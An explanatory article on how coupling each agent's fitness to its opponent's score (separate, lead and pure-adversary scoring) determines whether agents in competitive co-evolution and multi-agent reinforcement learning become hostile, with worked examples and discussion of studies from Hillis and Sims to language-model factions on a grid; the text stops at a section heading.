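# When Training Makes Agents Opponents: How Objectives Are Coupled in Competitive Co-evolution and Adversarial Multi-Agent Training

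## What makes two agents in the same training run opponents?

Competitive co-evolution and adversarial training produce programs, robot controllers and language-model behaviour by having candidates improve against each other rather than against a fixed test. Researchers have applied them to sorting algorithms, board games, network security, image generation and, more recently, the search for prompts that make a language model misbehave. These methods are attractive because each candidate faces a harder test as its rivals improve.

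Whether two agents in the same training run are opponents depends on how each agent's objective refers to the other's result, and on whether each agent can affect that result. Labelling one "attacker" and the other "defender" does not make them opponents, and neither does running them in the same simulation.

### The co-evolution loop

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and gives each one a fitness score. Selection keeps the candidates with high fitness or lets them have more offspring. Variation creates the offspring by changing a parent at random (mutation) or combining parts of two parents (crossover). After enough rounds, the population usually gets better at whatever the fitness score measures.

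Usually the designer writes the fitness function in advance, and a candidate gets the same score no matter who else is in the population. In co-evolution, a candidate's fitness comes from its interactions with other candidates that are also changing. The handbook chapter *Coevolutionary Principles* presents this as an approach to problems where nobody has a function for scoring a candidate on its own. A poker strategy, for instance, can be scored only by playing it against other strategies.

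Casas (2015), in *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*, credits W. D. Hillis with the first use of the idea in evolutionary computing, in 1990. Hillis was evolving sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order, and his search kept getting stuck on mediocre designs. He added a second population of test lists. A network's fitness rose with the number of lists it sorted correctly, and a list's fitness rose with the number of times it made a network fail.

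O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security*, give a typical version of the loop, with a population of attacking programs and a population of defending ones:

1. Fill both populations with random programs.
2. Produce a new batch of attackers from the old ones by selection, mutation and crossover.
3. Run the new attackers against the current defenders, which stay fixed in the meantime.
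4. If the best new attacker beats the worst old one, put it in the old one's place.
5. Do the same for the defenders, against the attackers as they now stand.
6. Go back to step 2, for a set number of generations.

Steps 3 and 5 involve two design choices. The first is which programs meet. With 100 programs on each side, pairing each attacker with one defender takes 100 contests, while having every attacker meet every defender takes 10,000. With only one contest each, a program's result depends heavily on which opponent it draws. The second choice is how to combine several outcomes into one fitness value: the designer can take the average, the best, the worst or the median. With any of these, the scores of two attackers that met different defenders are not quite comparable, so selection is based on a noisy ranking.

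Recent versions change what evolves and how it is revised more than they change the loop. In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) evolve written rules. Two factions of language-model agents, Blue and Red, each follow a ranked list of instructions in plain English, and a language model proposes revisions instead of random mutation. Blue's list changes first, against Red's latest list, and Red's then changes against Blue's new one. The two factions play a few episodes, and the researchers average the scores.

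In self-play, an agent's opponents are copies or earlier versions of itself. In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), a language model writes small programs that fight for control of a simulated computer, and each new program has to defeat all its predecessors. Joint reinforcement learning works in a similar way, though it involves no breeding. Each agent has a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. Reward serves as fitness, and the adjustments serve as selection and variation. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) accordingly puts self-play, image generators trained against detectors, and teams of learning agents in one family. To belong, a system must have at least two units that both change and keep reshaping each other's further evolution, rather than just exchange information.

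### Two conditions for opposition

Two sides can co-evolve without becoming hostile, as bees and flowers do. Training turns one side against the other only if two conditions hold.

For two agents to be opponents, they need an interaction channel, meaning that some action available to one changes the other's score. Two factions gathering wood on separate islands have no channel, so no choice of reward will make either a threat to the other. The objective must also reward using the channel. If Red can burn Blue's woodpile but Red's fitness is the same whether or not the pile burns, burning it gives Red no advantage and probably takes time Red could have spent chopping.

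*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) provides a formal counterpart. It represents a decision problem as a diagram whose arrows show causal influence, running from the agent's decision, through whatever it affects, to the agent's utility. For example, a system recommends posts and earns clicks. Posts influence the user's opinions, and opinions influence clicks, so the system may have an incentive to shift opinions. According to the earlier preprint *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), a diagram allows an incentive to control a variable X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility. If X is the opponent's score, the part of the path from the decision to the score is the interaction channel, and the part from the score to the utility is the objective. Cutting either part removes the incentive.

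The criterion shows only whether an incentive is possible. If a path exists, some set of numbers would produce the incentive, but the incentive may be weak, and a search may not find the behaviour. The analysis also covers a single decision, so it fits one half of the training loop, when the other side stays fixed, better than it fits the full process, in which both sides change.

### Putting the opponent into the fitness

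The simplest way to supply the objective is to subtract the opponent's score from one's own:

$$F_{\text{own}} = S_{\text{own}} - \lambda \cdot S_{\text{opp}}$$

Here $S$ is the score each side earns in the environment, $F$ is the fitness that selection or training maximises, and the coupling weight λ sets how much the opponent's score counts against one's own. Separate scoring has λ = 0, and lead scoring has λ = 1, so each side maximises its margin. Pure-adversary scoring, where only the opponent's score matters, is the limit as λ grows. Dividing the fitness by λ changes no ranking and gives $S_{\text{own}}/\lambda - S_{\text{opp}}$, whose first term approaches zero in that limit.

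Kumar and colleagues use all three. Their score for a faction is 0.5 times its productivity, plus 0.3 times its survival rate, minus 0.2 times its rate of "friendly fire" against its own members. Every term concerns the faction itself. The fitness target is either this score, this score minus the opponent's, or (for Red only) 1 minus the opponent's, where the added 1 again changes no ranking. They report the same measure in all three cases, so readers cannot tell from a graph's label which target was used.

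An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice matters. Suppose Red can build quietly, raid Blue's stores, or abandon its own projects and wreck everything.

| Red's behaviour | Red's score | Blue's score | Separate (λ = 0) | Lead (λ = 1) | Pure adversary (1 − Blue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.6** | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Raid | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | **0.2** | 0.7 |
| Wreck | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | **0.9** |

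A different strategy scores highest under each target. Raiding overtakes building once λ passes 1/3, and wrecking overtakes raiding once λ passes 2. If the channel is closed, so that Blue scores 0.6 whatever Red does, "build" scores highest under lead scoring, as it does under separate scoring. Every strategy then scores 0.4 in the pure-adversary column, so selection cannot distinguish between them.

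### Zero-sum, general-sum and the game of tag

In a zero-sum game the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so one side's gain is the other's loss. *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (Cheung and Tao, 2020) requires that total to be zero, but a constant that no player can change doesn't affect anyone's choices. If both sides use lead scoring, their fitnesses add up to zero in any environment. If Red maximises 1 minus Blue's score while Blue maximises its own, the total is always 1. In a general-sum game the total can vary, so the players may share some interests. Nominal opponents may even collude by settling on behaviour that rewards both without testing either.

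Sometimes the rules of the environment make two agents opponents, without any opposing term in the scoring formula. In *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag* (1994), Reynolds evolved short programs that steer a simulated vehicle around an empty plane. Two vehicles play for 25 steps. One starts as "it" and passes the role to the other by getting within a vehicle's length. Each player's score is the share of steps it spends free of that role. In one game that Reynolds illustrates, an evolved player is free for 14 steps and its opponent for 11, so they score 56% and 44%.

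This is formally separate scoring, since a player's fitness contains only its own free time, but the two scores in a game always add up to 1, so a player that gains by escaping lowers its opponent's score by the same amount. Substituting $S_{\text{opp}} = 1 - S_{\text{own}}$ into the formula gives $(1+\lambda)S_{\text{own}} - \lambda$, which ranks players the same way for λ = 0, λ = 1 or any larger value.

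Reynolds drew all his players from one population of 1,000 to 5,000 programs. Each new program played four games against each of six randomly chosen members, and its fitness was the average of the 24 scores. He chose each parent by taking the best of seven random programs. He made room for each child by removing the worst of seven random programs half the time and a single random program the other half, so that a mediocre program with one lucky score could not stay in the population indefinitely.

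Because the vehicles had no momentum, the optimal strategy was known to be turning straight towards the evader when pursuing and straight away from the pursuer when evading. Reynolds did not use this strategy to calculate fitness, only to measure the population's progress. In a run where the pursuer moved 25% faster than the evader, the optimal player at first stayed free 93% of the time against the population. After 22,000 programs, this fell to about 60%. A program from the end of the run scored 49.3%, nearly even, over 100 games against the optimal player.

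An earlier run bears on the first condition because it went differently. Pursuer and evader had equal speeds, so a pursuer could not catch an evader that drove straight away. Pursuers became good at catching incompetent evaders, which then died out. The fitness was as opposed as before, but even the best pursuer could now do little to affect its opponent's score. This resembles disengagement but is less severe. In disengagement, one side wins or loses every contest, so selection can no longer favor some of its opponents over others.

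### Splitting a game into common and opposed parts

Most situations lie between pure competition and pure cooperation, and the players' payoffs can be split exactly into a common-interest part and an opposed part. Let $A$ be the first player's payoff and $B$ the second's. The common-interest part is $(A+B)/2$, which both players receive. The opposed part is $(A-B)/2$, which the first player gains and the second loses. The sum of the two parts is $A$, and the common-interest part minus the opposed part is $B$. Kalai and Kalai (2011) point out in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* that every two-player game has exactly one such split.

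In their example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor earns 3 dollars per customer and the second earns 1. If they pick the same place, they split its customers equally.

| First vendor | Second vendor | Profits (A, B) | Common part | Opposed part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | Airport | 120, 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Airport | Beach | 240, 200 | 220 | 20 |
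| Beach | Airport | 600, 80 | 340 | 260 |
| Beach | Beach | 300, 100 | 200 | 100 |

Suppose the first vendor is on the beach and the second is deciding whether to move there from the airport. Moving costs the second vendor 140 dollars through the common part, which falls from 340 to 200, but brings in 160 through the opposed part, which falls from 260 to 100. The second vendor moves for a net gain of 20 dollars, and the pair's joint takings drop from 680 to 400. If the second vendor valued each of the other's dollars at only seven cents, staying at the airport would be the better choice.

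The coupling weight acts directly on these two parts. Call them $C$ and $O$. With the same λ on both sides, the fitness formula becomes

$$F_1 = (1-\lambda)\,C + (1+\lambda)\,O, \qquad F_2 = (1-\lambda)\,C - (1+\lambda)\,O.$$

At λ = 0, the common and opposed parts count equally. At λ = 1, the common part drops out. At λ = −1, the opposed part drops out, so the players are a team. Above 1, the common part has negative weight, so a side can gain by making things worse for both, which is why wrecking eventually won in the invented example.

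The size of the opposed part does not measure conflict, though. In *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) give a game in which each player has a good action worth 1 and a bad action worth −1, whatever the other player does. There is no channel between the players and so no conflict, but the split still yields an opposed part of plus or minus 1 whenever their actions differ, because one player is then doing better than the other.

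Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, explain this oddity through strategic equivalence. Two games are equivalent if, with the others' choices held fixed, each player's payoff differences between its own options are the same in both games. A game in which each player's payoff depends only on its own action is equivalent to both a zero-sum game and a common-interest game. The same is true of lead scoring without a channel, where the fitnesses add up to zero but each side still does what it would have done alone. Candogan and colleagues prefer a different decomposition, which first removes the part of each payoff that the player cannot influence. The split into zero-sum and common-interest halves is easier to use for tracking how λ changes a fitness, as long as one checks separately that each side can affect the other's score.

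## Why do separately scored agents often fail to become adversaries?

Suppose Red can spend a turn either gathering or raiding. Gathering adds 3 to Red's score and leaves Blue's unchanged. Raiding adds 2 to Red's score and takes 2 off Blue's. Under separate scoring, gathering is the better choice for Red because Blue's loss doesn't count. Under the fitness $S_{\text{own}} - \lambda \cdot S_{\text{opp}}$, gathering still raises Red's fitness by 3, but raiding raises it by $2 + 2\lambda$, so raiding is better only when λ exceeds 0.5.

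The same comparison works for any harmful action. Let $c$ be the amount of its own score that Red gives up by choosing the harmful action over its best harmless one, and let $d$ be the damage to Blue's score. The harmful action has the higher fitness when

$$\lambda \cdot d > c.$$

In the example, $c$ is 1 and $d$ is 2. If three raids in four leave Blue unharmed, and Red still earns 2 on average, the average damage drops to 0.5 and λ has to exceed 2, so even lead scoring would favour gathering. If Blue keeps its stores behind a wall that no raider can cross, $d$ is zero and no value of λ produces raids. If raiding earns Red more than gathering, $c$ is negative and separate scoring alone selects raids.

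Separately scored agents therefore tend to leave each other alone when harming a rival has drawbacks for the attacker. It often does, because an attack takes time and may provoke a counterattack.

### When subtracting the opponent's score changes nothing

If Blue can't affect Red either, the wall example is one of the games that Hwang and Rey-Bellet class as equivalent to both a zero-sum and a common-interest game. Suppose Red's payoff is $u(r)$ for its action $r$, and Blue's is $v(b)$ for its action $b$. Subtracting $v(b)$ from Red's payoff and $u(r)$ from Blue's gives payoffs of $u - v$ and $v - u$, which make a zero-sum game. Adding the same terms instead gives both players $u + v$, which makes a common-interest game. The agents behave the same way in both games, so they can be described as either complete enemies or perfect teammates.

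Setting a coupling weight is the same kind of operation. Red's fitness becomes $u(r) - \lambda v(b)$, but Red's action doesn't affect $v(b)$, so the action that maximises $u(r)$ also maximises the new fitness. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play*, show that equivalent games have the same best responses, even if a player's payoffs are also multiplied by a positive constant. A learner that reacts only to best responses therefore behaves identically in both games. One example is fictitious play, in which each player chooses the best response to the average of its opponent's past choices.

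Subtracting the opponent's score can still affect evolutionary search, which estimates fitness from a few noisy contests. If each candidate meets a different opponent, the subtraction adds the random variation in the opponent's score to that in the candidate's own. With λ = 1 and two independent scores of equal variance, the variance of the fitness doubles. The best strategy doesn't change, but selection needs more contests to find it.

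The class of games equivalent to both a common-interest game and a zero-sum game is wider than the wall example, though. In a two-player game, a player's gain from switching between two actions can change when the other player switches too. The game is equivalent to a common-interest game only if this change is the same for both players, and to a zero-sum game only if the two changes cancel. Both conditions hold only when the changes are zero, so the class consists of games in which the gain from switching never depends on what the other player does.

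That still allows one player to hurt the other. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2011), in *Decompositions of two player games*, treat the Prisoner's Dilemma as the model case. In a common version, two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 4 and its partner gets 0. Defecting always gains a player 1 point and, through the interaction channel, always lowers the other's score by 3. The coupling weight λ therefore matters: players who counted each other's points at more than a third of their own would cooperate. So the equivalence result alone doesn't show that λ is irrelevant. λ is certain to have no effect only when a player's actions don't change the opponent's payoff.

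Hwang and Rey-Bellet also show that each player in such a game nearly always has one action that is best whatever the opponent does. The worked example belongs to this class if Blue gets the same choice between gathering and raiding. Once λ passes 0.5, Red should raid every Blue it meets, and no change in Blue's behaviour gives Red a reason to adapt. Raising λ can therefore make Red an attacker without starting an arms race. An arms race also requires the value of Red's attack to depend on what Blue does, for example because Blue can post guards.

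### Two factions on a grid

Kumar and colleagues tested separate scoring on agents that could hurt each other. Three Blue and three Red language-model agents move around an 8×8 grid for 40 turns. Each faction has two buildings to complete, which take 150 wood, 120 stone and 30 gems. In one turn an agent can move, gather, deposit what it carries, give it away, send a message or rest. It can also try to steal another agent's load, which succeeds 40% of the time, or attack another agent, which succeeds 25% of the time. No agent can see which faction another belongs to. The agents run on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which also proposes the revisions to their rules.

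Each faction's score is the sum given earlier, $S = 0.5\,P + 0.3\,V - 0.2\,C_{\text{ff}}$, where $P$ is productivity, $V$ is survival and $C_{\text{ff}}$ is friendly fire. Productivity means progress on the faction's own buildings, and all three terms run from 0 to 1 before weighting. A faction that finishes its buildings, loses nobody and never attacks its own side scores 0.8. Each dead member lowers the score by 0.1, and the faction also loses that member's labour.

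The equation comes from a cooperative experiment in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026), where two teams shared one set of rules. That version subtracted points for any aggression. The two-faction version subtracts them only for friendly fire, on the grounds that attacking the other side is a legitimate tactic. This change removed the penalty for hurting Blue but added no reward for it.

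The cooperative world also had an "Overseer", a rule that eliminated the agent with the smallest total deposits every ten turns. Setting a rival back therefore helped an agent survive as much as depositing more did. Kumar and colleagues switched the Overseer off for the two-faction game because they could not have distinguished its eliminations from Red's kills. It is doubtful that leaving it on would have made Red hostile. In their earlier paper, the best evolved rules led to no aggressive actions even with the Overseer on. Individual agents had a reason to sabotage their rivals, but the search selected rules rather than agents, using a score for the whole society that penalised conflict.

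In the test of separate scoring, Blue kept those evolved rules throughout. Under them, agents deposit needed resources at once, share surpluses and avoid aggression unless attacked. Red started with three hostile rules: attack or steal from the other side, hoard resources, and put one's own survival first. The search then revised Red's rules for 30 generations, using Red's own score as the fitness.

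Red's score rose from 0.483 to 0.602 by the seventh generation, then moved between 0.49 and 0.60. Blue's stayed between 0.65 and 0.73. The two scores were almost uncorrelated (+0.088), and their sum ranged from 1.09 to 1.31. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Red had become a second productive faction, gathering for its own buildings, because its score did not reward damaging Blue.

### Was the objective what was missing?

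Red was capable of hurting Blue. When Kumar and colleagues controlled Red with a 20-line script that walked each agent to the nearest non-ally and attacked, Red wiped out Blue by the eighth turn. The script had an advantage because its allies were already identified, while Red's language-model agents had to work out who theirs were. But language models can also act on the hostile rules. In the earlier cooperative world, when all six agents followed the same three rules, a third of their actions were aggressive and none of them survived any of the ten runs, although the Overseer probably caused some of the deaths.

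Under separate scoring, Red had little reason to use these means and several reasons not to. Two of the five other agents that a Red agent can meet are its teammates, so attacking one of the five at random hits a teammate 40% of the time. Killing a teammate lowers Red's score by at least 0.1, while killing a Blue agent earns nothing directly. Blue's agents also fight back, and they seldom carry much worth stealing because they deposit their loads as soon as they can. In the worked example's terms, $c$ was probably well above zero.

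Red's score contains only Red's own quantities, but these depend partly on Blue, because both sides gather on the same grid and Red can deposit a stolen log just like one it has gathered. Kumar and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they conclude from the score that Red's search had no gradient towards harming Blue. If wood had been scarcer or theft more reliable, the same equation could have selected agents that steal.

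The evidence is also weak because it comes from a single run, with each score averaged over two episodes. Red's later scores fell almost to their starting level, so part of the rise to 0.602 may be luck. Even if we treat the 30 generations as independent, a correlation of +0.088 is compatible with true values from about −0.28 to +0.43. The varying sum proves little, because the factions' scores can add up to different totals even when their fitnesses are exactly opposed.

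We also can't conclude from the scores that Red stopped attacking. Blue fields six agents over two episodes and could still average 0.65 if three of them died, provided it finished its buildings. Kumar and colleagues don't report the number of attacks in this run or Blue's score in a run without Red. Blue's steady score suggests that Red did not get better at harming it, but Red may have done a constant amount of harm throughout.

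A rival explanation is that the language model revising the rules is biased towards productive ones. Kumar and colleagues found signs of this when they rewarded Red only for lowering Blue's score, again with two episodes per evaluation. Productive rules reappeared in Red's list, and its fitness fell from 0.871 in the fifth generation to 0.508 in the thirtieth. Such a bias would also draw a separately scored Red away from sabotage. But bias probably isn't the whole explanation, because under lead scoring, with the same Blue and the same hostile starting rules, Blue's score fell as low as 0.54, well below its lowest score in the separate-scoring run.

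The experiment covers only half of the co-evolution loop because Blue's rules never changed. Kumar and colleagues mention pilot runs in which both factions evolved under separate scoring and both scores collapsed towards zero within 15 generations, but they give no data or explanation. Scores should not have collapsed if both factions kept improving at their own buildings. A software fault may have been responsible. In other runs, they report that the model wrote rules with syntax errors, the search kept the broken rules as parents, and both sides scored zero for generations. The factions may instead have destroyed each other, which would count against the claim that separate scoring produces peaceful builders.

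### Armed rivals that avoid a fight

*Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (Fanti, 2023) offers some independent support, from reinforcement learning rather than evolved rules. Two agents share a walled room. Each has a short-range weapon and can pick up items that restore health. A safe zone shrinks until it vanishes, and staying outside it is slowly fatal. Fanti varied the reward and the condition that ends an episode.

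| Reward | Episode ends when | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| +1 for each step alive | both are dead | They don't seek each other out, but usually attack at close range |
| +1 for each step alive, −1 for each step dead | only one is alive | They avoid hurting each other |
| As above, plus 100 for a kill and −100 for dying | only one is alive | Erratic behaviour, with few kills |

In the middle row, killing the opponent ends the episode, so the killer stops earning reward. An agent trained only on its own reward therefore learns to hold back. Fanti calls the resulting agents "pacifist". They were armed and could still attack. In one variant, they used the attack action freely when nobody was near and almost stopped when the opponent came within reach.

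The top row is less reassuring. Killing the opponent there neither ends the episode nor earns anything, and Fanti sees no clear incentive to fight, yet the agents attacked when they happened to meet. Attacking may have had a small benefit, since a dead opponent can't hit back. Or it may have made almost no difference to the reward, in which case nothing in training would have discouraged it. With $c$ close to zero, separate scoring selects neither for nor against hostility.

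Even when agents were rewarded directly for killing (bottom row), kills rose slowly and stayed close to zero. Fanti suggests that an agent could get more reward by surviving longer than by risking an early fight for the bonus. The agents might also have needed more time to learn to fight, since he trained each variant for 10 million steps, far fewer than in the larger studies in this field.

Drone racing shows how a reward for one's own progress can discourage tactics against a rival. Most earlier systems reward a drone continuously for getting closer to the next gate. A drone that blocks an opponent or swings wide to pass one leaves the direct line and earns less. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, dropped the progress reward. They trained two drones together and gave each 10 points for passing a gate first, 5 for passing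 it second, and 50 for completing the lap first, with penalties for crashes and violent steering. The drones learned to block and overtake, though the reward had no specific term for either.

This isn't a clean test of separate scoring, because the drones that Pasumarti and colleagues trained purely on progress flew alone. When they trained two drones with the progress reward, they added a bonus for overtaking, so none of their comparisons shows how two drones rewarded only for progress would treat each other. The experiment does illustrate the drawback of blocking under a progress reward, which is that the blocking drone loses distance and gets no reward to make up for it.

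Rewards for individual skill can still be useful early in training. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), simulated agents start with a reward for basics such as standing and walking, because a humanoid that keeps falling over hardly ever wins and so learns little from the contest. That reward shrinks to zero over the first 10 to 15% of training, after which the agents train only on the result of the contest.

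### When hurting a rival pays by itself

Separately scored agents do become hostile when harming another agent raises their own score. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) showed this with a game called Gathering, in which two agents on a grid collect apples worth 1 point each. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a while. Hits earn no points, but removing the other agent leaves the shooter alone with the apples.

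*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses the game to test policies written by language models. In its settings, an apple grows back after 25 steps, and a player who has taken two hits sits out for 25. Shooting benefits the shooter if it collects more extra apples in those 25 steps than it missed while chasing and aiming. If apples are so plentiful that one player can't pick them all, the shooter gains nothing from the rival's absence.

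Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a hit kept a player out, and trained the agents for 40 million steps in each setting. Agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or the removal was longer. The reward counted only an agent's own apples in every case, so a designer could not have predicted from the scoring formula alone whether the agents would fight.

Agents were also more aggressive when they gave more weight to future reward, since shooting takes time now and brings apples later, and when they had larger neural networks. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, which an agent can do while mostly ignoring others. A separately scored agent may therefore be peaceful only because it hasn't learned to attack profitably, and a more capable agent in the same environment might attack.

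Leibo and colleagues then played policies trained in harsh settings against policies trained in easy ones and recorded what each earned. Where the results formed a social dilemma, it was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma. Aggression was the better choice for each player, partly because it brought more apples and partly because a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never got time alone to collect any. Both would have earned more by leaving each other alone. The gather-or-raid example has the same additive structure as the simple Prisoner's Dilemma above, but separate scoring leads to peace in the first because raiding lowers the raider's own score by a point, and to harm in the second because defecting raises the defector's score by a point.

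How much an agent gains by harming others can also depend on the other agents around it. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of test games for multi-agent learning, includes one in which nine players claim territory by painting it. The designers wanted an aggressive player that still pursued the game's ordinary reward, so they trained it alongside others that received a bonus for zapping players. It frequently attacked others and tried to take their resources, even though it received no such bonus itself. This is probably because a player that holds back has trouble keeping territory when others zap it anyway. In a co-evolving population, then, $c$ can change as the other agents change, and a few aggressive members may be enough to make attacking worthwhile for the rest.

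## What changes when each side is scored on its lead over the other?

Scoring each side on its lead makes any game zero-sum and removes any interest the two sides share. If Red and Blue each score 0.6 in one run and 0.1 in another, both sides get a fitness of 0 in both runs.

Red now gains from any attack that hurts Blue more than it hurts Red. It also has no reason to protect what both sides value, because a ceasefire worth 0.3 to each side, or a fire that takes 0.3 from each, leaves both fitnesses unchanged.

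The fitness also stops tracking progress. If two evenly matched sides improve at the same pace, both fitnesses stay near 0 for the whole run, as they would if both sides got worse at the same pace. Anyone running such a search also has to record the raw scores to tell whether the sides are improving.

### What a lead costs in a simple market

A textbook market, the Cournot duopoly, shows how expensive this can be. Two firms sell the same product, and each chooses how much to produce. The price is 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If the firms produce $q_1$ and $q_2$, Firm 1 earns $q_1(12 - q_1 - q_2)$.

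A firm that maximises its own profit produces $(12 - q_2)/2$. When both firms do this, each produces 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If they agreed to produce 3 each, each would earn 18, but either firm could then gain by producing more.

Now let each firm maximise its lead. Firm 1's fitness is

$$(q_1 - q_2)(12 - q_1 - q_2) = (12q_1 - q_1^2) - (12q_2 - q_2^2).$$

Firm 1 controls only the first bracket, which is largest at $q_1 = 6$. Firm 2 is in the same position, so both produce 6, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. The table shows why Firm 1 leaves the profitable outcome while Firm 2 is still producing 4.

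| Firm 1's output | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit | Firm 1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 20 | −5 |
| 4 | 4 | **16** | 16 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 8 | **4** |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

If Firm 1 raises its output from 4 to 5, it loses 1 unit of profit and Firm 2 loses 4. Once both firms produce 6, neither can improve its lead by cutting output. If Firm 1 cuts its output to 5, the price rises to 1 and Firm 1 earns 5 instead of nothing, but Firm 2 earns 6. Firm 1 is now behind, so the change counts as a loss under lead scoring.

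Each firm's best output is 6 whatever the other firm does, so both move to 6 and stay there. As in the gather-or-raid example, no arms race follows.

### Virtual creatures and Dota heroes

Lead scoring is much older than the language-model experiments. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of rigid blocks, along with the simulated nerves that drove their joints, in a world with gravity and friction. Two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube and had eight seconds to get control of it. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are their final distances from the cube, the first creature's fitness was

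$$f_1 = 1 + \frac{d_2 - d_1}{d_1 + d_2}$$

and the second creature's was $2 - f_1$.

This is a lead divided by the total distance, so only the ratio of the two distances matters. A creature that finishes 2 units from the cube, level with its opponent, has a fitness of 1. It can raise this to 1.33 either by finishing 1 unit away or by pushing the opponent out to 4. Sims wanted creatures to do both, and he wanted selection to favour wide margins over narrow wins. He also gave extra credit to a creature that wrapped itself around the cube.

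Most of his runs had two species, and each creature played one contest per generation against the best member of the other species from the generation before. The most interesting contests came when both species had learned to reach the cube. Some creatures then pushed their opponents away, and others covered the cube with their bodies. One nudged the cube aside and pinned its smaller opponent down. But in at least one run, one species succeeded early and the other never learned to counter it.

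It's hard to tell how much of this the formula caused, because Sims ran no version that scored a creature only on its own distance. Covering the cube would have scored well under that rule too. Most creatures also behaved the same way whatever their opponent did, so adaptation happened mainly between generations. Because fitness was relative, its curve could not show whether late creatures were better than early ones, so Sims had to collect the best creatures from many runs and play them against each other. The winner, by a narrow margin, was a two-armed creature that batted the cube to one side with one arm and caught it with the other.

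OpenAI later used a similar subtraction on a far larger scale. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, which learned to play a video game where two teams of five "heroes" try to destroy each other's base. Only one team can win, so the contest itself is zero-sum. But a game lasts about 20,000 decisions, and a single reward at the end makes it hard to tell which of them were good. OpenAI therefore added smaller rewards for things that human players consider useful, such as 0.006 for each unit of gold and 4.5 for destroying certain towers, and a penalty of 1 for dying.

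These extra rewards were not zero-sum. Both teams can collect gold from computer-controlled units throughout the game, so the gold reward alone would have encouraged both to prolong the match and gather gold instead of fighting. Berner and colleagues removed this shared incentive by subtracting the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's reward.

Early in a game, before a time discount shrinks these rewards, a hero that picks up 100 gold gains 0.6, and each of the five enemies loses 0.12. A hero that dies loses 1, and each enemy gains 0.2. The reward table lists a penalty of 0.6 for killing an enemy hero, because a kill already brings so much gold and experience. Subtracting the other side's rewards counteracts this penalty by turning the victim's loss into a gain for the killer's team.

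OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. Berner and colleagues report no run without subtracting the other team's rewards, so how much the subtraction contributed is unknown. They also trained a smaller version on wins and losses alone. It learned much more slowly but came to beat a hand-written bot consistently, so the agent could learn from competition without the extra rewards.

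Discarding the part of the reward common to both teams was harmless in Dota because it came only from rewards the designers added as hints, and the teams had no real shared interest. On the grid where Red and Blue each have buildings to finish, the common part reflects an interest the two sides really do share.

### Red and Blue on the grid

Kumar and colleagues switched to lead scoring after Red, when scored separately, turned into a second faction of builders. In the first run they changed nothing else, so Blue's rules were again fixed and only Red's evolved. Red never got ahead in 30 generations. Its lead averaged −0.27 and peaked at −0.079 in the tenth generation.

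They followed this with a run that made lone attacks harder and three runs in which both sides evolved. The table compares these runs with the separate-scoring run. For the separate-scoring run, the table gives the lead as the range that the two factions' scores allow from the seventh generation on. In the other rows, the raw scores are averages over the five to seven generations for which Kumar and colleagues list values.

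| Run | Red's lead | Blue's score | Red's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scoring, Blue fixed | −0.24 to −0.05 | 0.65 to 0.73 | 0.49 to 0.60 |
| Lead scoring, Blue fixed | average −0.27 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Same, but attacks need an ally nearby | average −0.663 | 0.56 | −0.07 |
| Lead scoring, both evolve | average −0.005 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Same, both see all six agents | final +0.267 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
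| Same, only Red sees all six | final +0.415 | 0.07 | 0.32 |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison, and the added hostility looks modest. Blue's average fell by about 0.05 from the middle of its earlier range. Each death lowers a faction's score by 0.1, so the drop equals about one extra Blue death every two episodes. Blue's scores also became less steady, varying by 0.19 across the seven listed generations, compared with 0.08 across all 30 generations of the separate-scoring run. Blue's rules were the same throughout, so Red was probably having some effect on it.

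This lowered Red's own score by about 0.18, more than three times as much as it lowered Blue's, so Red did worse even when scored on its lead. The separately scored Red was not selected for its lead, yet it stayed closer to Blue. From the seventh generation it was never more than 0.24 behind, while the Red selected for its lead was 0.27 behind on average.

A search that was good at maximising the lead would have found the builders' rules and kept them. So Kumar and colleagues are right that the new target rewards harming Blue, but this run is weak evidence that the search could use that reward. Like the separate-scoring run, it was done only once, with two episodes per evaluation, and subtracting the opponent's score probably made its fitness estimates noisier. An early poor revision that survives can hold back every generation descended from it.

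#### Attacks that need an ally

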